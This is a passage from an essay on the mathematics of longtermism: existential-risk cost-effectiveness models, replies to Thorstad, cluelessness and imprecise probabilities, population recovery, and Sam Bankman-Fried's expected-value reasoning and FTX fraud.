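Ignoring other dangers causes a similar problem. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost of saving a year of life by spending $250 billion on biosecurity, meaning protection against natural and engineered diseases. They assumed that the money would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%, and that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. Thorstad adds a total existential risk of 20% per century to their calculation. If b is the part of this risk that comes from biology, a 1% cut in b this century adds

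10^12 × 0.01 × b ÷ 0.2

years of life, where 10^12 is the number of years that 10 billion people live in a century. The table compares the cost per year of life under the three estimates of b that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used.

| Biological risk per century | No other risks | 20% total risk, lower biological risk in all centuries | 20% total risk, lower biological risk this century only |
|---|---|---|---|
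| 0.5% to 2% | $0.13 to $0.50 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 |
| 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $36,000 to $100,000 |
| 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $62,500 to $3.1 million |

GiveWell's best charities save a year of life for roughly $100, which is better than anything in the last column. But the comparison is a little unfair to biosecurity, because people who put the total risk at 20% usually think engineered diseases account for a substantial part of it. They wouldn't accept the small biological risks in the lower rows. If half of the 20% came from biology, the same formula would give $50 per year of life, about half the cost of GiveWell's best charities.

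Thorstad's remaining correction concerns the number of people. Estimates such as 10^36 lives in the Milky Way describe how many people a place could support, while demographers ask how many will be born. Women worldwide had an average of more than five children in 1965 and now have about 2.3. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if the average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if nothing kills humanity first. MacAskill imagined a future with 5 × 10^16 people, about two million times as many.

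Projections over many centuries are very uncertain, and groups with large families might come to make up most of the population. Thorstad answers that birth rates are falling in those groups too, and that children often don't copy their parents' family size.

The rate of growth matters even if people do settle space. The philosopher Christian Tarsney compares spending $1 million on global health with spending it to prevent extinction, assuming that people will start spreading out at a tenth of the speed of light within a thousand years. He finds that preventing extinction does more good if the later risk is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad supposes instead that each colony needs a thousand years to fill up before it sends settlers to the next star, five light years away. Preventing extinction then does more good only if the risk is below about 0.15% per century.

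Digital minds would escape much of this criticism. Someone could program them to copy themselves and expand, so their numbers might come close to what the available energy can support. Thorstad points out that anyone who wants the largest possible population might therefore have to favour the safety of digital minds over the welfare of future humans. Correcting the population estimates makes the argument depend even more on a transhumanist future.

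### How small a chance of safety is enough?

Thorstad's models show what follows if the risk stays high, but nobody can be certain that it will. Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher who defends longtermism, argues in *Rule high stakes in, not out* (2025) that even a 1% chance of an enormous future makes the expected stakes enormous. He thinks it is a mistake to base every calculation on the likeliest model.

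Suppose you are 99% sure that the risk will always be 20%. You give a 1% chance to a future with two dangerous centuries followed by ten million safe ones. In the first case, cutting this century's risk by a tenth gains 0.1v. In the second, it gains

0.02 × 0.8 × 10,000,000v = 160,000v.

Multiplying by 1% leaves 1,600v, so the unlikely case accounts for nearly all of the expected gain. It would contribute less than the likely case only if its probability were below about 1 in 1.6 million. Thorstad finds the arguments for the time of perils inconclusive, but that isn't enough to show that the probability is so low.

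*Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, makes a similar point about uncertainty over the risk itself. A British government review of climate change assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction every year, which leaves less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks this rate is at least ten times too high. At a tenth of the rate, the chance of surviving is about 37%. Someone who finds the two rates equally plausible should therefore put the chance at about 18%, which is half the optimistic figure and about 4,000 times the pessimistic one.

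The same essay distinguishes dangers that persist from dangers that people face only once. Nuclear war could happen in any year. But if the main danger from superintelligence is that people will lose control of the first such system, those who survive that transition may not face it again. The essay puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10%. A reader who asked why it was 5% and not 0.5% or 50% was told that the figure was a subjective judgement.

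A commenter on Chappell's essay objected that believing in a long future is itself overconfident, because the risk in some distant century would have to be absurdly small. The commenter withdrew the objection after noticing that the risk could fall gradually. If it is 1 in 5 this century, 1 in 6 in the next, 1 in 7 in the one after, and so on, the chance of surviving N centuries is 4/(N + 4). The sum of these chances over every N is infinite, so a future that could last forever has infinite expected value.

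The commenter gave up too soon. The total grows so slowly that ten million centuries of equal value are worth only about 58v. That is more than the 4v of the constant-risk model, but far less than ten million v. A gradual decline in risk produces astronomical stakes only if the value of each century also grows. If it grows linearly, for example, the same centuries are worth about 40 million v.

### Thorstad's answer

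In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), Bentham's Bulldog repeats Bostrom's calculation for 10^52 lives but gives that figure only a 0.01% chance of being right, so lowering the risk by 10^-20 gains an expected 10^28 lives. If there is only a 10% chance that lasting safety is possible, and only a 10% chance that a civilisation saved from one catastrophe will survive long enough to reach it, the expected gain is still 10^26 lives.

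Thorstad replied to both writers in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), on his blog Reflective Altruism, where he calls their move the "nontrivial probability gambit". He thinks they give substantial probabilities to extraordinary claims without offering much evidence. Anyone can invent another extraordinary claim, such as that everyone in the future will have to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and Thorstad would happily give that one a probability below 10^-100. The time of perils hypothesis is more plausible, but the versions that produce astronomical numbers require risk to be very high today, fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and then stay low without exception for perhaps a billion years. Thorstad doesn't think it is obvious that this combination deserves a probability anywhere near 1%, or even near 10^-15.

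He also warns that each use of the gambit lowers the expected value. A defender who gives a 1% chance to lasting safety, another to a vast population and another to a moral theory has divided the expected value by a million. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate was that AI safety would save 40 trillion times as many lives per dollar as bed nets. After six discounts of this kind, AI safety would still be 40 times ahead, but a seventh would put nets in front. Their estimate for pandemics would stay ahead of nets after at most four discounts. With their restricted estimate of 10^14 future people, AI safety would stay ahead after at most one.

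However, the discounts multiply like this only if the claims are independent. A superintelligence that ended the danger might also settle the galaxy and fill it with digital minds, in which case all three claims together would have a 1% chance of being true. Some of the discounts may already be included in the estimate, since Greaves and MacAskill chose 10^24 partly because they were unsure about larger futures.

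In the comments on the post, Chappell objects that the essay was about how to combine models and never tried to show that the hypothesis has a 1% chance. Chappell also denies that Thorstad's starting probabilities should count as the default. Another commenter says the comparison with carols is poor, because hardly anyone would want to bring about that future, whereas people in every generation will want to avoid dying in a catastrophe.

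Chappell's logic is sound, and "probably false" is too weak a conclusion for Thorstad's purposes. But Thorstad is right that the 1% needs an argument, especially since everything else depends on it. The desire to survive is a reason to think lasting safety is more likely than 1 in 1.6 million, though that desire has not kept today's risk low. It is much weaker support for the probability Bentham's Bulldog assigns to a future with 10^52 lives, because that future also requires conscious computers on a cosmic scale.

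### Where the saved probability goes

Preventing an extinction may not raise the chance of an enormous future by much, even if that chance is good. A treaty that stops a war in 2049 might leave the same rivals with the same weapons, and they might fight in 2050 instead, so the world would have gained only a year. In the constant-risk model with a 20% risk per century, about half of the worlds that survive this century end within the next three, and only about 1 in 5 billion lasts another hundred centuries. Most of the probability removed from early extinction therefore moves to futures that are only slightly longer.

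It would be just as hasty to assume that this always happens. Curing a baby of a dangerous infection usually adds decades to its life, because children who survive infancy face much lower risks. Humanity is in a similar position if the risks it faces now are unusually high and will later fall, as the time of perils hypothesis holds. The length of the future gained also depends on the project, since removing the cause of a danger is more likely to open up a long future than postponing the danger by a year.

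### Would humanity recover from smaller catastrophes?

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between them was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only extinction prevents all future generations. His argument assumes that the survivors would eventually rebuild the population. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023; published as a book chapter in 2025) tests this assumption against standard economic models of how many children people have.

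Alexandrie and Eden compare catastrophes by a long-term value ratio, which is the percentage of all present and future lives lost divided by the percentage of present lives lost. In an extinction, both percentages are 100, so the ratio is 1. If half the population died and the population later recovered, the ratio would be far below 1. They assume that governments already spend money wherever it best protects people alive today. An extra dollar then does equal good for present people whichever danger it goes to, so a donor who cares about the future should choose the danger with the highest ratio.

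The models disagree about recovery:

- If social norms determine family size, survivors have as many children as they would have had anyway. A 50% loss of population is permanent, and the ratio is 1.
- In the model of Thomas Malthus, natural resources limit the population. Survivors have more land each, become richer and have more children until the population recovers. The ratio is below 1.
- In the Barro–Becker model, which economists often use for modern societies, a labour shortage raises wages. This makes children easier to afford but also makes time spent raising them more costly. With Alexandrie and Eden's figures, the population partly recovers from losses below about 13%, while larger losses grow over time. The ratio is highest for a catastrophe that kills about 35% of people.

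A population may recover even less from a catastrophe that also destroys factories and cities. If a nuclear war kills half of all workers and destroys half of all machines, each survivor has as many machines as before, so wages and family sizes don't change and the population stays at half the size it would otherwise have been. In a later summary, Alexandrie adds that if natural resources shrink by the same proportion, none of the three models predicts a recovery.

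The reverse should also hold, so adding people and capital together should permanently enlarge the population. Alexandrie and Eden put the cost of saving a life with bed nets at $5,000 and one person's share of the world's capital at $40,000. A donor could therefore permanently increase the population by one part in eight billion for $45,000. If there would otherwise be 10^24 future people, that comes to 275 billion extra lives per $100. This is more than 1,000 times Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for pandemic work, but about a quarter of their estimate for AI safety.

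Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking the figure literally, since it assumes that the Barro–Becker model will hold indefinitely. A deeper problem is that the figure of 10^24 comes largely from scenarios in which people or digital minds fill the space available to them, so resources limit the population as in Malthus's model. In that model the population recovers, and one extra life today adds almost nothing in the long run. The example still shows how easily a huge future population makes any action with a supposedly permanent effect look like the best use of money. Parfit's argument is safest if Malthusian conditions return, which Alexandrie and Eden think could happen if machine labour grows until it runs short of energy or land.

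### Are all surviving futures about equally good?

So far, every calculation has treated survival as the main thing that matters. Bostrom's Maxipok rule does the same, since it recommends maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* accepts that the far future matters enormously but rejects the rule. It divides the benefit of an action into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if humanity does avoid one. If an action changes these to P′ and K′, its benefit is

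(P′ − P) × K + P′ × (K′ − K).

The first part comes from making a catastrophe less likely, and the second from making the surviving futures better. Maxipok is a good guide only if the second part is always small compared with the first. That would be true if nearly all possible futures were either very good or nearly worthless and no action could produce anything in between. The essay calls this condition Dichotomy.

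To illustrate the problem, the essay describes a world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from bioweapons this century from 1% to zero, but would also be more authoritarian and make civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. Under maxipok, this government should be created, even though the expected value of the future would fall from 0.99K to 0.95K.

One reason to believe in Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation might eventually discover what is best and do it. But a dictator with permanent power might learn what is best and not care, or avoid arguments that could change their mind. Another reason is that value may have an upper limit that most decent futures would come close to. The essay argues that there is no similar limit on how bad a future could be, so futures with a lot of suffering could still differ greatly in value.

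The best use of resources might also produce thousands of times more value than any ordinary use, so that only futures devoted to it count for much. The essay leaves this open but notes that different groups may control different parts of space. If a tenth of them used their resources in the best way, the future would have about a tenth of its possible value, which is neither excellent nor worthless. Persuading a few more groups to do the same would improve the future even if it prevented no catastrophe.

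Maxipok is only a rule of thumb, so a few counterexamples don't refute it. It should be judged by how often it gives bad advice compared with other simple rules. The essay's suggested alternative is to work on any "grand challenge" that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%, such as the legal rights of digital minds or the ownership of other star systems. This rule covers more of what might matter but is harder to use, because people disagree more about which society would be best than about whether extinction would be bad.

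The alternative also requires that improvements last. Most political arrangements don't last, but the essay argues that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by keeping exact copies of itself and checking that its goals have not changed. Groups that settle distant stars first might also be able to defend them permanently.

Thorstad's question about constant risk applies to these arrangements too. Suppose civilisation will last for ten million centuries, and the world government's restrictions have a 1% chance of ending each century. They would last about 100 centuries on average and reduce the future's value by roughly 0.00005%. Removing a 1% risk of extinction would then be worth about 20,000 times as much as avoiding the restrictions, and it would be right to follow Maxipok after all.

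## Can the probabilities be known well enough to multiply?

Nearly all of these models start from a guessed probability, such as the 20% risk per century or any figure for the chance of lasting safety. If the guesses are poor enough, multiplying them by a large population only makes the error larger.

### Invented numbers beside measured ones

Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, who host a podcast together, base their criticism on the philosopher Karl Popper. Their target was an early draft of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, in which a donor called Shivani has $10,000 to give. The draft assumes 10^15 future people and supposes that $1 billion of AI safety work lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe by 0.001%. Shivani's donation to AI safety would then save

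10^15 × 10^-5 × (10^4 ÷ 10^9) = 100,000 lives,

while bed nets, at $3,500 per life, would save about 3.

In *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)*, Masrani calls this comparison "the methodological error of equating made up numbers with real data". The $3,500 is based on measurements of malaria and of how nets affect it, but the 0.001% isn't based on any measurement. Readers may trust the two figures equally when they appear in the same calculation.

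Masrani and Chugg also complain that no evidence could refute the conclusion. Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some observation could show it to be false. But even if research showed that the 0.001% was 30,000 times too high, AI safety would still come out slightly ahead of nets. If the figure was a million times too high, a defender could assume more future people. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate rose from 10^15 in the draft to 10^24 in the 2021 version, and their advice stayed the same.

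This is a fair complaint about the largest population estimates, but the calculation doesn't always favor work on existential risk. With 10^14 future people, asteroid and pandemic work rank below bed nets. There is also evidence for some of the inputs, such as the number of large asteroids and the birth rate. One dry day doesn't refute a forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance, but anyone can check whether it rains on about 70% of days with that forecast. Nobody can run that check on a chance of one in ten billion, so the objection is most serious for the smallest probabilities.

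Popper argued more generally that history can't be predicted, because its course depends on discoveries that nobody can know in advance. Masrani adds that someone in the year 1200 could not have given the internet a low probability, because they could not have thought of it. But some claims about the distant future don't depend on discoveries. For example, if humanity dies out in 2100, nobody will be alive in 2200. Popper's argument is a stronger objection to estimates of how good people's lives would be if humanity survived.

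Masrani also claims that the expected value of the future is undefined because there are infinitely many possible futures. In an endless row of alternating black and white balls, half seem to be black. If the same balls are rearranged so that two black ones come before each white one, two-thirds seem to be black. This shows that counting can't produce probabilities for an infinite set, but they can be assigned in other ways. For example, if the possible futures have chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the chances add up to one in any order.

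Wilkinson's *The unexpected value of the future* makes a more rigorous argument. It holds that the evidence supports a probability distribution for the future's value that has no average. In the Cauchy distribution, a standard example, extreme results are so common that the mean of a million draws is as erratic as a single draw. Wilkinson proposes an extension of expected value theory that can handle such distributions and still supports longtermism, but this defence needs a new rule as well as multiplication.

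### Averaging over uncertain probabilities

In *Expected Utility and the Case Against Strong Longtermism*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff replies to Masrani that people can average over probabilities they are unsure of. If the chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, they can treat it as 5.05% when making a single decision.

Averaging over uncertainty answers the complaint that longtermists pretend to be certain, but quantities that vary together have to be multiplied before they are averaged. Suppose two models of the world are equally plausible. In one, a project cuts the risk of extinction by 10^-5 and there are 10^10 future people. In the other, it cuts the risk by 10^-15 and there are 10^24 future people. Averaging the risk reductions and the populations separately, then multiplying the two averages, gives 2.5 × 10^18 expected lives saved. Multiplying within each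 model and then averaging gives about 5 × 10^8, which is five billion times smaller.

Freitas-Groff acknowledges that uncertainty could defeat the case for longtermism if the probabilities fell steeply enough as the size of the future increased. Thorstad's constant-risk model partly fits this pattern, because a world with more risk to remove also has a shorter future.

### When the probability is a range

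Averaging requires weights, and sometimes nothing justifies any particular weights. Imagine one urn with 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Someone who always uses a single probability will probably give red a 50% chance in both, while someone who allows imprecise probabilities will give 50% for the first urn and the whole range from 0 to 100% for the second. The second urn is a case of Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight.

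Suppose a $1 million project could do anything from raising the risk of extinction by one in a billion to lowering it by two in a billion. The same money spent on bed nets saves 250 lives.

| Lives at stake | Project at its worst | Project at its best | Nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 8 lost | 16 saved | 250 saved |
| 10^16 | 10 million lost | 20 million saved | 250 saved |

If only people alive today count, nets are better on every probability in the range. With 10^16 lives at stake, the project is far better on some probabilities and far worse on others. Under the maximality rule, one option ranks above another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability in the range, so here neither option ranks above the other. Counting the enormous future was meant to make the case for the project overwhelming, but it makes a previously negligible doubt large enough to prevent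 a ranking.

Taking the midpoint gives a gain of 5 million lives, but it would give a loss of 5 million if the worst case were an increase of three in a billion instead of one. Judging each option by its least favourable probability, as the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, would mean choosing nets. Freitas-Groff points out that this rule might lead to a different kind of longtermism, focused on preventing suffering in the far future.

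Greaves and MacAskill accept that probabilities may be imprecise but deny that any reasonable range is wide enough to undermine their conclusion. They don't think a reasonable range would include a probability at which AI safety work saves only 0.001 lives per $100. The researcher Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), thinks they underestimate how easily AI safety work could backfire, for example by making AI companies complacent. This worry is reasonable for AI but weaker for counting asteroids, so the objection has to be tested project by project.

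### Butterfly effects

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that unforeseeable effects are a problem for consequentialism, the view that only consequences make actions right or wrong. Greaves's *Cluelessness* illustrates the problem with someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and the delay can change which sperm fertilises the egg. Different people are born as a result, and what they and their descendants do matters far more than whether the old lady crossed safely.

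Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) describe Lenman's most extreme case. The Holocaust greatly changed who was born afterwards, so a consequentialist could hardly tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting it. But he obviously did, so Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

The number of changed lives grows with each generation, so these effects don't fade over time. They don't cancel out either. If 10,000 effects are each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, their total is typically about 80 units from zero. For a million effects, it is about 800.

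Greaves answers that the effects cancel in expectation, though not in fact. We have no more reason to think that helping the old lady will lead to the better set of children than that walking past will. If the two possibilities are equally likely, they add nothing to the difference in expected value, and only the visible benefit is left. *The Cluelessness Objection*, a page on an educational site about utilitarianism, applies the same reasoning to saving lives.

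This relies on the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probabilities when there is no more evidence for one than for another. The principle can contradict itself. If the possible colours of a book are divided into red and not red, the principle seems to give red a 50% chance, but if they are divided into ten colours, it seems to give red 10%. Greaves thinks the principle is safe in what she calls simple cases, where each possibility has an exact mirror image, as with the two sets of children.

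In complex cases, we have reasons to expect both good and bad long-run effects, but no clear way to weigh them. Bed nets might increase the population, which might speed up economic growth or strain natural resources. These effects aren't symmetric, so they don't cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would mean the problem affects more cases than Greaves believes.

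Andreas Mogensen, another Oxford philosopher, applied the maximality rule to such cases. He compared the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. If the unknown long-run effects could enormously favour either charity, the nets aren't better under every reasonable set of probabilities, so the rule doesn't rank them above the wishes.

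Cluelessness is therefore a problem for both sides of Greaves and MacAskill's comparison, and doesn't favour bed nets over work on existential risk. A critic who prefers nets because their effects are measurable has to explain why the nets' unmeasured effects don't matter.

### How quickly does influence fade?

Christian Tarsney built the model behind his comparison of extinction with global health (see the discussion of growth) to test what he calls the epistemic challenge to longtermism. Predictions get less accurate the further ahead they reach. If they lose accuracy faster than the stakes grow, the far future may matter little to a decision made today.

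In the model, a later event can wipe out the difference an action made, as a second catastrophe does in Thorstad's constant-risk model. If such an event has a 1% chance of happening each century, the difference has a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years, but only a 0.004% chance of lasting 100,000. If every century has the same value, the expected value of preventing extinction is then about that of 100 centuries.

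The result changes if value grows with the cube of time, as it might while people settle space. Growth then outpaces the fading for the first 30,000 years, and about 94% of the expected benefit comes between 10,000 and 80,000 years from now. Tarsney finds that the case for longtermism is strong for someone who simply maximises expected value, but on some plausible views that case depends on tiny chances of astronomical payoffs.

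Evidence about forecasting gives little support for estimates on that timescale. Kruus (2025), in *Axiological Cluelessness*, cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of experts' political and economic predictions fell towards chance within five years. The International Monetary Fund's main economic forecasts look only two years ahead. However, predicting that humanity will still exist requires much less than forecasting its economy. Tarsney's model needs a rate at which differences disappear, but nobody has observed enough of the relevant events to measure one.

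### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Even a range of probabilities requires a list of possible outcomes. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) argues that people's lists are too vague and incomplete to compare any two actions by their total effects, a condition it calls unawareness. The lists are incomplete because nobody has thought of some of the possible outcomes, and vague because each listed outcome, such as "misaligned AI takes over", covers a great many different worlds.

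His argument has three premises:

1. To prefer an action on impartial grounds, you need reason to expect that an idealised version of you, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If your understanding of the consequences is too coarse, you have no such reason in either direction.
3. Everyone's understanding of the total consequences of any two actions is that coarse.

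So concern for the good of everyone, at all places and times, gives no reason to prefer one action over another. Other moral reasons, such as honesty and compassion, still apply.

DiGiovanni's example supposes that research on controlling AI systems makes a takeover by AI less likely and several other futures more likely. The two right-hand columns differ only in how good a future under benevolent humans would be.

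| Future | Change in probability | Value, first estimate | Value, second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | −2 points | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans in control | +1 point | 2 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans in control | +0.1 points | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 points | 0 | 0 |
| **Net effect** | | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** |

In this example, the research does good only if the benevolent future is worth at least 1.42, about twice as much as the AI's, because only half of the probability taken from an AI takeover goes to benevolent humans. DiGiovanni says the numbers are made up and that this is the point. But the reversal depends on accepting the second estimate as reasonable, and someone with good grounds for thinking that benevolent humans would do far better than the AI can reject it. That would still leave two similar examples, in which the research accidentally raises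 the chance of a takeover or makes unknown futures more likely.

DiGiovanni argues that there is no reason to assume that unknown considerations are exactly as likely to be good as bad and therefore cancel out, because each newly discovered consideration is evidence about those still undiscovered. People may also be more likely to notice possibilities that interest them or that make their own plans look good.

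The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that people are unaware of many things in everyday life too, but can still make sensible choices. DiGiovanni answers that in everyday life people understand how their actions work and have a record of success with similar ones. They have neither when they try to improve the whole future, and altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that turned an apparently good plan into a bad one. This is a good distinction, but it makes cluelessness a matter of degree and doesn't establish that people are too clueless to compare any two actions.

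In August 2026 the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. The competition drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The winner, Elliott Thornley, argued that even someone with a range of probabilities can rule out some actions. Suppose there are two reasonable probabilities. Action A is worth 10 on one and 0 on the other, B is worth 0 and 10, and C is worth 4 on both. Flipping a coin to choose between A and B is worth 5 on both, which is better than C, so C can be ruled out.

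Another prize-winner, Magnus Vinding, objected that under the maximality rule a single outlying probability can block a verdict that all the others support. He suggested measuring how strongly the range favours an option. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two ranges by the sum of their half-widths. In the earlier example, the project's midpoint is 5 million lives and its half-width is 15 million, so it scores about 0.33 against nets. But if its worst case is three in a billion, the score falls to −0.2, so the formula still requires defensible endpoints.

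The judges, who included DiGiovanni and Mogensen, said the essays had not significantly changed their minds. One judge, Jesse Clifton, replied to Thornley that an action can be best under one reasonable probability and terrible under another, so being best under one of them is only weak support for the action.

### Is a long future good on balance?

Most calculations that favour preventing extinction assume that future lives will be worth living on average. Kruus examines what happens without that assumption. Human welfare has risen over recent centuries, but it might not keep rising for millions of years, and a large future could contain vast numbers of suffering animals or digital minds.

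In what Kruus calls strong axiological cluelessness, people know nothing about whether the distant future will be good or bad. Each good future has an equally likely bad counterpart, so the expected value of the long-run future is zero. Preventing extinction is still worthwhile, but only for the sake of people alive today and perhaps the next few generations.

Kruus applies this to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates for biosecurity, counting 50 years of life for each of eight billion people. Kruus's published figures mistakenly assume a 99% cut in biological risk, while the original estimates assume a 1% cut. The last column of the table corrects this.

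| Biological risk per century | Cost per year of life if the future is good | If its sign is unknown, as published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | $0.13 to $0.50 | $32 to $126 | $3,100 to $12,500 |
| 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $4,500 to $12,600 | $446,000 to $1.25 million |
| 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $7,900 to $395,000 | $781,000 to $39 million |

The published figures put the cost of biosecurity below GiveWell's roughly $100 per year of life only at the highest level of risk, and the corrected figures don't put it below that at any level.

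The mistake also affects Kruus's estimate of how likely a good future must be for biosecurity to match GiveWell's charities. With 10^16 years of future life at stake, Kruus finds that a 50.1% chance is enough on four of the six estimates. The corrected figure is about 81%. Many people would accept 81%, but defending it takes an argument about the future, whereas 50.1% requires hardly any optimism.

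A separate calculation in the preprint, which doesn't contain the mistake, finds how likely a good future must be for the expected value of the future to equal 10^14 good lives. The answer is 50.01% with 10^18 future people and 50.00000001% with 10^24. Kruus concludes that the case for preventing extinction is robust if the future population is large enough. But for someone whose estimate of that probability ranges from 49% to 51%, a larger population only increases both the possible gain and the possible loss.

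Good and bad futures aren't quite symmetrical, because people try to make their own lives better and hardly anyone tries to make their own life worse. This gives some reason to lean towards optimism, though less so for beings who can't protect their own interests, such as farm animals. Greaves and MacAskill add that some work on AI would remain valuable even if the future were bad on average, because it could improve a civilisation that is going to exist anyway. That reply covers only part of existential risk, and Kruus, citing Tarsney, doubts that other attempts to improve the far future would have lasting effects.

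### Every choice implies a weighting

Defenders' best answer to all these objections is again that a donor who refuses to estimate a probability still acts on one. Someone who spends $1 million on bed nets instead of a project that could affect 10^16 lives is acting as if the project would lower the risk of extinction by less than 2.5 × 10^-14. Leaving that number unstated only makes it harder for others to criticise.

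A strong reply to Masrani and Chugg, who prefer charities with measured results, is that the measurements cover only near-term effects, and ignoring the other effects treats them as if they added up to zero. Gregory Lewis, another critic of imprecise probabilities, adds that people who use precise best guesses make better decisions. Short-term forecasting, where people can compare their guesses with what happens, provides some evidence for this, but it is weak evidence about the next 10,000 years.

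The reply works less well against ranges of probabilities, because a choice doesn't always reveal a precise judgement. Someone torn between two very different careers will probably stay torn if one of the salaries rises by $10. If they had judged the careers exactly equal, the $10 would have settled it. Similarly, a donor who can't compare the nets with the project still won't be able to if the nets save 260 lives instead of 250. DiGiovanni argues that having to pick something doesn't show that there was an impartial reason to pick it.

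Defenders can answer with another money pump. Suppose the donor starts with nets that save 260 lives, swaps them for the project, and then swaps the project for nets that save 250. The donor doesn't consider either swap a change for the worse, but ends up saving ten fewer lives. DiGiovanni replies that the argument works only if the donor ignores past choices. A donor who remembers giving up the better nets can refuse the second swap, but then the right choice depends on what they used to have as well as on their current options.

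*A case for ignoring unawareness*, an essay shortlisted in the competition, considers a more practical response. If unawareness leaves people no reason to choose anything, they lose nothing by assuming that the argument is wrong. But they do lose something if they also have reasons to act based on honesty, compassion or duties to people nearby. In that case, a donor who can't tell whether the project helps or harms the far future still has a good reason to buy the nets, because they protect children from malaria.

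## What has happened when people acted on the calculation?

Some critics think the calculation is dangerous as well as unreliable. A person who believes enormous good is at stake may stop caring about honesty, other people's property or even other people's lives. The best documented case is Sam Bankman-Fried, who said he went into business to make money for charity. He is serving a 25-year sentence for fraud at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange he co-founded. Most of the other dangers critics describe, such as surveillance states, nuclear war and the replacement of humanity by machines, are predictions.

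### Double or nothing

In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, recorded in January 2022, Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a fairly pure utilitarian. He felt "very strongly" that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare, judging a gamble only by its average result. The interviewer, Tyler Cowen, offered him a version of Hurka's button, with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried's main caveat was that creating the second Earth wouldn't double the total value if people would have settled it anyway. Cowen objected that anyone who kept playing would end up with nothing. Bankman-Fried replied, "Well, not necessarily," because the game might also lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

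Bankman-Fried reasoned about money much as he had about the thought experiment. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, which gives careers advice to effective altruists, the host suggested that staking $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for a selfish person but "not so crazy" for an altruist, because extra money soon stops improving its owner's life but can keep helping others for longer. Bankman-Fried completely agreed, and had just argued that the world's problems could absorb at least $100 billion. He had founded FTX on this basis. He gave it a 20% chance of success, which made him the most optimistic person at the company, and thought that an expected one-fifth of a leading exchange's profits was still worth pursuing.

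People who start companies often take such risks openly, and there was nothing wrong with his doing so. But the argument for risk neutrality is about margins. A small donor can ignore risk because winning or losing hardly changes a cause's total funding. Bankman-Fried was by then the largest single source of money committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects. If he lost everything, those projects would lose their most valuable grants, while doubling his fortune would pay for less urgent ones. He also estimated a less than 10% chance that he would end up giving away under $1 billion. After FTX collapsed that November, 80,000 Hours added a note to the interview withdrawing its praise of him.

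### The fraud at FTX

FTX customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, according to the judge who sentenced Bankman-Fried. A jury convicted him in 2023, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in June 2026. *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026) reports that the court found he had assured customers their money was safe while spending it on real estate, political contributions and investments. He applied for a presidential pardon the same week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026).

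Most of the evidence about Sam Bankman-Fried's motives comes from Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm, Alameda Research, and pleaded guilty to fraud. She had sent lenders balance sheets that hid about $10 billion Alameda had borrowed from FTX customers. Godoy and Cohen report in *Sam Bankman-Fried played by his own rules, Caroline Ellison testifies* that she told the jury he didn't think rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" fitted into his utilitarianism. According to a courtroom report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Blast from the past, SBF edition* (2023), he had also talked of being willing to flip a coin that might destroy the world if winning would make it twice as good.

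At sentencing, the judge, Lewis Kaplan, described Bankman-Fried as a man "willing to flip a coin as to the continued existence of life" (Cowen 2024, *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*).

### How far does the philosophy explain the fraud?

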